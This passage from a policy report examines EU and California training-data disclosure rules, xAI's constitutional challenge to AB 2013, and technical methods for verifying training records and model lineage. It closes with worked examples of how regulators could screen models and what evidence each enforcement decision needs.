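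Nvidia's summary is the most useful of the five for tracing lineage. It lists the immediate parent and the names and versions of six outside teachers, all from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. In a separate summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, Nvidia explains which versions are quantized copies that it didn't train separately. Bruckner found that a model Nvidia had derived from Llama wrote more like Qwen models than like Llama ones. If Nvidia used Qwen's outputs for that model too, distillation would be a plausible explanation that outsiders could hardly have inferred from the model's replies.

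Nvidia's list of datasets is less helpful than it looks. One entry, for text extracted from Wikimedia pages, appears 20 times with the same link and nothing to show how the datasets differ. The company also left the field for crawled websites blank.

Nvidia has less reason for secrecy than its competitors, because anyone can examine the model's weights and it makes most of its money from chips. Still, its example shows that a large company can name its teacher models without obvious harm to its business. All five summaries are the developers' own accounts. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly but will not check individual works against the training data.

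### California's AB 2013

California's law covers more developers than the EU's but requires them to disclose less about lineage. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post documentation about their training data before releasing a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the law applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

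Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out what the documentation has to cover. The twelve topics are:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a range is enough
4. the types of data
5. whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
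7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
9. how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Nothing on the list requires a developer to name a base model or teacher. A company could fine-tune an existing model and accurately describe its own fine-tuning data without ever mentioning the parent model. For synthetic data, developers have to disclose little more than whether they used it. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes slightly further by acknowledging "synthetic distilled data", but the law doesn't require Inflection to say whose model it distilled.

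A modification counts as substantial if it materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, and this can include fine-tuning. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the law sets no compute threshold. It exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or open-weight models. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) therefore urges companies that fine-tune models to work out whether they count as developers. It also discusses California's general law against unfair competition as the likely means of enforcement, since AB 2013 sets no penalties itself.

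The disclosures have been thin so far. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs, so a reader could not use it to tell any two OpenAI models apart. OpenAI gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and says that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. It also says that it first used the datasets in 2021, which presumably refers only to systems covered by the law, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 by 2020.

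Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's disclosure, which goes through the required topics in order and explains more. Neither company identified specific datasets, and Goodwin expects other developers to follow these first examples. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the formatting that Claude wrote Anthropic's document. Formatting is weak evidence, and an AI-written disclosure could still be accurate, so the lack of detail is the more serious criticism.

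SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It requires them to disclose almost nothing about training. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with SB 53, describes how it handles risks. The law uses compute mainly to determine which models it covers.

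### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. Earlier sections described its commercial case for secrecy. In court, it has to show that the law violates the US Constitution, and it makes three main arguments.

xAI first argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. Courts apply this test to some kinds of compelled speech. It requires the government to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to that interest, which is very hard to do. Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague for a developer to know how much it must disclose.

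California replies that the law requires developers to disclose ordinary facts about a product. In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state calls this "classic commercial speech", for which the government needs a weaker justification. It says the facts help consumers compare systems and see where a system's biases or limitations may come from. It also argues that a high-level description satisfies the law and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

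On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must advance a substantial public interest without restricting speech much more than necessary. According to AI Law Wiki, Bernal accepted that xAI had enough at stake to sue but rejected the property claim because its allegations were too general. xAI had offered no proof of unique datasets, particular dataset sizes or proprietary processes that disclosure would destroy. If the state did take its property, xAI could sue for compensation later.

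xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its reply brief in September, it argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. The court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, which suggests some concern about the law's open-ended wording. As Popular AI reports, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal is only about whether to block the law temporarily for xAI. The constitutional questions remain open, and developers must comply in the meantime.

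xAI's conduct in Europe bears on both sides of the argument. While the appeal was under way, it published two summaries for the EU that cover much of what California asks for, including sources, rough amounts, collection dates, licensing and synthetic data. It is hard to see how a similar summary would destroy valuable secrets in California. But the European form has fixed boxes, so a company knows when it has finished. California's twelve topics come with no such form, and xAI can reasonably say that it doesn't know how much detail the state might eventually demand.

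The more California defends the law by stressing that general descriptions are enough, the harder it will be for the state to demand specific datasets later. If the court upholds the law for that reason, disclosures like OpenAI's five paragraphs may be all the state can get.

### Whether the summaries are worth having

Orr thinks that even a detailed list of data would hide the reasons behind a dataset. Orr borrows the phrase "transparency theater" from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek for disclosures that look like accountability but don't produce it. Copyright holders can't tell from OpenAI's California disclosure, for example, whether their work is in the data, and readers can't judge from it whether the data might disadvantage particular groups.

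The summaries largely support this criticism. A reader can learn that OpenAI and Google both filter their data for quality, but not how they define quality or what they removed. Those decisions could easily matter more than the sources, especially among developers that all start from Common Crawl. Part of what Orr wants may already exist, because the EU requires many developers to record their main design choices and the reasons for them in the confidential documentation.

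Supporters see published summaries as a beginning. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), argues that transparency is often the first step toward accountability, since a society can't oversee companies that hide all the relevant information. The record in Europe gives this view some support. In less than a year, the number of summaries rose from 5 to 80, OpenAI began to name teacher models, and xAI made the second version of its summary more specific. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the Commission can also review the form based on experience.

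Small developers also received good grades. Tech Policy Press, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported early in 2026 that open-source developers were ahead of the large companies. If a small developer like Pleias can complete the form well, cost is not a convincing excuse for OpenAI or Google. But the small developers had mostly decided to be open before the law required it, so their summaries don't show how much disclosure would hurt a company that depends on secrecy.

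Two changes to the European form would probably reveal more about how models are related than longer lists of data would. The form could require developers to name every model whose weights they started from, including models never put on the market, using a code name if necessary. It could also require them to name every teacher model, instead of letting them answer "other models". Together, these changes would let readers distinguish sibling models from independently trained ones, without revealing any filtering rules or reward designs.

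The framework from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which DiMolfetta reported in October 2026, would extend disclosure beyond synthetic data to the other ways companies use AI to develop new models. Companies can use an existing model to write training code, choose data or grade a new model's answers. Neither the EU's public form nor AB 2013 requires them to name a model used only for those tasks, even though it may have strongly influenced the result. Companies would have to follow the group's proposal only if Congress made it law.

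## How regulators could check training claims and use lineage evidence

The EU's AI Office can ask a developer for its private training records, but these are of little use for enforcement unless someone can check that they are true. Researchers have proposed ways to do this without publishing the records. An inspector could repeat parts of the training, or the developer could supply a mathematical proof or train on hardware that signs a statement of what it ran.

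### Checking a training transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how an inspector could check which data produced a model. The developer gives the inspector a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The term "training transcript" comes from Shavit's earlier paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

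Repeating the whole training run would be the simplest check, but a government would have to spend as much on compute as all the developers it audits combined. In Choi and colleagues' method, the inspector runs tests that need little compute on every segment of training between two checkpoints, and repeats only a few segments.

Under the protocol, the developer hashes every item in the dataset before training, producing a short code for each that changes completely if any part of the item changes. It combines these codes with a random number of its own and hashes the result to get a seed, which determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. The inspector can later regenerate both, so the developer can't start from another model's weights and pass them off as random. It also can't substitute a different dataset afterwards, because changing a single character would produce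 a different order that didn't match the checkpoints.

After training, the inspector takes these steps:

1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the finished model, and recompute the seed, the starting weights and the data order.
2. For each segment, take 1% of the passages the model supposedly trained on and measure how much better it predicts them at the end of the segment than at the start.
3. Look for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes or in the model's loss on held-out text, which the developer kept out of training.
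4. Retrain the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and compare the results with the recorded checkpoints.

Like the training-order test, the second step relies on models memorizing recent text better than older text. If the stated order were false, each sampled passage would have an even chance of improving more than the typical training passage. If 70 out of 100 improved more, the p-value would be about 0.00004, which is strong evidence that the order is genuine.

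The inspector can also estimate the largest share of the stated data that the developer could have skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out passages fall below some level of improvement, and 4% of the supposed training passages do too. Skipped passages should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below that level. The developer can therefore have skipped at most 4/10, or 40%, of the segment.

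Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and then simulated several kinds of false transcript:

| False transcript | Evidence against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | A jump in the weights; later checkpoints don't remember the earlier data | Caught |
| Hides that jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no memory of their supposed data | Caught |
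| Omits data that the model trained on | Unusually large weight changes; retraining gives different weights | Caught when the hidden data added 50% to a segment, or 5% if it was of a different kind |
| Lists data that the model never trained on | Too many passages look like held-out ones | Detectable even when 5% was missing |

The first two steps require four 1% samples per segment, and running a model takes about a third as much compute as training it, so these tests add 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3%, to the compute used for training. Retraining ten of 1,000 segments adds another 1%. Ten segments chosen at random would almost certainly include one with hidden data if the developer had hidden data in half of them, but the chance would be only about 10% if it had hidden data in ten. The inspector would then depend on the jumps in the third step.

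These tests provide practical evidence but not proof. Choi and colleagues say that the tests would miss a modest amount of data hidden in a few segments, so they can't yet reveal copyright violations or a small amount of material planted to create a backdoor. The largest model in the experiments had about a billion weights. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

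The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates the data during training and nobody can hash it in advance. That is a serious gap, since much of the recent progress at OpenAI seems to have come after pretraining. The protocol only partly covers distillation. A teacher model's replies would appear in the training data, but it wouldn't show where they came from.

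The inspector also has to see the data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Until then, the developer would share only hashes. The inspector would also need suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead retrain a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints more often until the pieces are small enough for the inspector to repeat.

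### Hardware that signs for its work

Some processors can run programs in a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it ran. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended this to language models using Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 chips. The system hashes the inputs and outputs of operations such as fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation. Without seeing the models or the data, a regulator could receive a signed statement that fine-tuning model A on dataset B produced model C, which would verify one link in a family tree. These measurements added less than 11% to the time common operations took in the protected environment.

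The regulator has to trust Intel and Nvidia. The security analysis also leaves out physical attacks on the hardware, a gap that matters if the developer under inspection owns the building where the hardware is kept. The system can attest to statistics about a dataset, but a hash alone doesn't show what the dataset contains.

These protections are also hard to scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that they did not yet work for jobs spread over several graphics processors, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. That is already partly out of date, because *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had by August described newer chips that encrypt the links between the processors in one system. Protecting a whole data centre is still much harder than protecting a single system.

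*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses trusted hardware only for spot checks. A company fine-tunes a model for a customer on ordinary machines. It divides the computation into small blocks, for example four layers over three training steps, and hashes the model's internal state at the edges of each block. It gives the hashes to the customer, who later picks some blocks to check. A trusted processor repeats just those blocks, and the weights never leave the company. A regulator could take the customer's place. The method assumes that the company has published a hash of the base model, so a regulator could use it to confirm that a product came from its declared base model, but not where the base model came from.

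### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a stated computation without revealing the private data or weights. Nobody has to trust a chip maker. Checking the proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning with a small adapter takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that speed, proving a job of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds a step, or two to four days for a job of that length.

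Proving a whole pretraining run is not yet feasible. If the thousandfold ratio held for pretraining, a proof of IBM's $2 million final run for Granite 3 8B would cost about $2 billion.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited proof, in which the developer first commits to a set of weights using a code that would expose any later change. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well those weights predict it. Proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The time doesn't depend on how long the model trained, because the proof doesn't cover training. The proof could confirm that a developer had not swapped in a better-behaved model for a safety test, but it provides no direct evidence about the model's training data or the models it was derived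 from.

An auditor could in principle use the same kind of proof to run the training-order test on a closed model, since the test requires only the probabilities the model assigns to chosen passages. But a million passages, at 41 seconds each, would take about 475 days on one processor. An inspector with access to the weights could get the same probabilities with far less computation.

### Verification in California

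Regulators need people who can use these methods. In a November 2026 Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning its capacity to test models and check what companies report. They also recommend that the state ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They expect early decisions, such as which companies the rules cover and how detailed their safety frameworks must be, to affect the state's oversight for years. These recommendations concern the risks of advanced AI in general, but inspectors who can check a company's safety claims could probably learn to check training records as well.

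*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued that transparency is not enough without independent verification, and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies that distorted public understanding despite the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes that passage in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and argues that, because SB 53 lacks a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce it only in fairly egregious cases.

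*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report certain safety incidents, and that Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. None of the three laws specifies what evidence developers must keep. This gap would be especially damaging for training histories, because nobody can cheaply recreate a missing checkpoint or a lost data order. A duty to save them would have to come before any inspection programme. California's November 2026 proposals include independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These monitors could be useful if their job included confirming that records were made during training and not afterwards.

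### What a regulator could do with lineage evidence

Regulators will inspect only a few developers. For the others, they could use the lineage tests described earlier. How accurate those tests need to be depends on what the regulators want to do.

Suppose a regulator recalls an open model because it gives dangerous help with weapons. Copies and fine-tuned versions may remain online under other names. If their weights are public, the regulator can compare those weights with the recalled model's. If a company offers a version only as a chat service, the regulator has to judge from its replies or order the company to provide the weights. Missing a derivative leaves a dangerous model in use, while misidentifying an unrelated product as a derivative could take it off the market.

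Regulators can use weaker lineage evidence to trace a known flaw, because a false alarm would lead to only one unnecessary test. Ogawa and colleagues cite research in which prompts designed to get past a base model's safeguards worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed on unrelated models. A regulator that learned of such prompts could use declared parents, or even similarities between models' replies, to decide which models to test first. The direction of descent matters because a flaw that first appeared in a fine-tuned model won't be in its parent.

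A claim that a company built its model from scratch is harder to check, because lineage tests can refute it but can't confirm it. They compare the model only with the candidates an investigator has, and the real parent may be a model that nobody published. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their method could help developers defend themselves against false accusations. It could help with an accusation about one particular model, but it couldn't show that the developer's model had no parent. The regulator needs the starting weights and early checkpoints to establish that. Either kind of mistake is serious in a competition like South Korea's, where a company could lose its place unfairly or win public money for someone else's work.

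Lineage could also help a regulator decide which earlier safety tests still apply. If a new product is only a quantized copy of a tested model, repeating a few tests may be enough. If the developer also put it through reinforcement learning, the earlier results may be of little use. The regulator needs the weights or training records to find out what changed as well as whether the models are related. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, for example, labelled one lightly fine-tuned model a quantized copy. If the fine-tuning had weakened that model's safeguards, a rule exempting quantized copies would have let it skip tests it needed. Mistaking a quantized copy for a fine-tuned model would only mean repeating some tests.

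### Screening 10,000 models

Most models in a large collection don't derive from the one a regulator is looking for, so even an accurate test can produce many false alarms. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 models derive from a recalled base. A test catches 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other models | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

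The test flags 288 models, and 98 of them, about a third, are flagged wrongly. If only 20 of the models tested were derivatives, it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag about 100, so more than four-fifths of the flags would be wrong.

An exact test, by contrast, lets the investigator choose the false-alarm rate. With a threshold of one in a million, the chance of any false alarm among the 9,800 other models is about 1%. Such a strict threshold would normally mean missing more derivatives, but Zhu and colleagues' p-values for related models were all far below it.

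A regulator can't simply demand the same strictness from a similarity score. The score's false-alarm rate is measured by testing it on pairs of unrelated models, and showing this way that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million pairs without a single false alarm.

It still makes sense to start with a screen that needs little data. If all 10,000 were seven-billion-parameter models, the full downloads would total about 150 terabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only a sample of each model, 1 to 3 terabytes in total. At two minutes a model, it would finish in two weeks on one computer. If it performed like the test in the example, the regulator would then need the full weights of only 288 models, about 4 terabytes.

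For models available only as services, the regulator could use the training-order test as the second stage if it obtained the base model's training order from that model's developer. At Kuditipudi and colleagues' estimate of $179 a model, testing all 10,000 would cost about $1.8 million, compared with about $52,000 for the 288. Qiu and colleagues likewise describe lineage tools as a first screen before more expensive checks, such as expert examination.

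The second stage should use a different kind of evidence from the first. Comparing replies again would probably repeat any false alarm caused by shared training text, but comparing weights should not.

The second stage also can't recover the ten derivatives that the screen missed. When a miss is dangerous, the regulator should make the screen less strict. A version that caught 99% of derivatives and wrongly flagged 5% of other models would flag 198 derivatives and 490 other models. The regulator would have to examine 688 models instead of 288, but the screen would miss only two derivatives.

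### How much evidence each decision needs

No law sets a standard of proof for lineage. A reasonable one would depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the regulator could reverse it:

| Decision | Enough evidence | Consequence of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model for a known flaw | Similar replies, or a declared parent | One unnecessary test |
| Ask a developer for its records | A flag from a screen | Some staff time and legal costs |
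| Suspend a suspected copy of a recalled model | An exact test of the weights with a very small p-value | Lost business until someone corrects the mistake |
| Fine a developer or publicly accuse it of copying | An exact test, records that show the direction of descent, and the developer's reply | Lasting damage to a company's reputation |
| Accept that a model was built from scratch | A checked transcript, or starting weights and early checkpoints | Not applicable; the danger is approving a copied model |

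Even an extremely small p-value is not enough to justify the heavier penalties, because it shows only that two models are related. The accused company may have made the parent model itself or had permission to use it, as Cursor did with Kimi. Ko's retracted accusation against Upstage is a good reason for regulators to hear the developer's reply before announcing a finding.

### Developers who disguise a model's origin

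A determined developer can defeat some of these tests, so a regulator should never treat a negative result as clearance.

But many undeclared derivatives probably result from blank or mistaken entries on sites like Hugging Face rather than from disguise, and ordinary tests would find many of them.

A developer who uses further training to disguise a model's origins also needs more compute and can make the model worse, as happened in three of the clearest failures of the training-order test. The training may hide one kind of evidence and leave another. The developer would also need training logs, compute bills and employees' accounts that matched the false story. If the law required developers to declare a model's parents, signs of disguise would be evidence that a false declaration was deliberate.

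Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to get away with it. Inspections can then deter lying without catching every false record. For example, if they catch one in five, and the fine is ten times what the developer gained by lying, the expected fine is twice the gain. Fines will not deter a developer beyond the regulator's reach, such as an anonymous uploader or a company in a country that won't cooperate.

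### Whether inference would let developers avoid disclosure

Supporters of publishing training histories may worry that developers could use better lineage tests as an excuse not to disclose where a model came from, since outsiders could work it out themselves. Legislators might find this argument attractive, because paying for tests is easier than fighting companies over trade secrets.

The argument fails because the most reliable tests require a model's weights or the order of its training data. A developer that releases neither can prevent outsiders from running most of them.

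A regulator would get more from lineage tests by using them to check developers' declarations. A law could require every developer to name its model's parents and teachers, and the regulator could test a sample of the answers, much as tax authorities require people to file returns and compare them with reports from banks and employers. A mismatch would help the regulator decide whose records to inspect. Without declarations, it would have to search for a parent among every model it could obtain. If it found no match, it would also have no statement from the developer that could later prove false.
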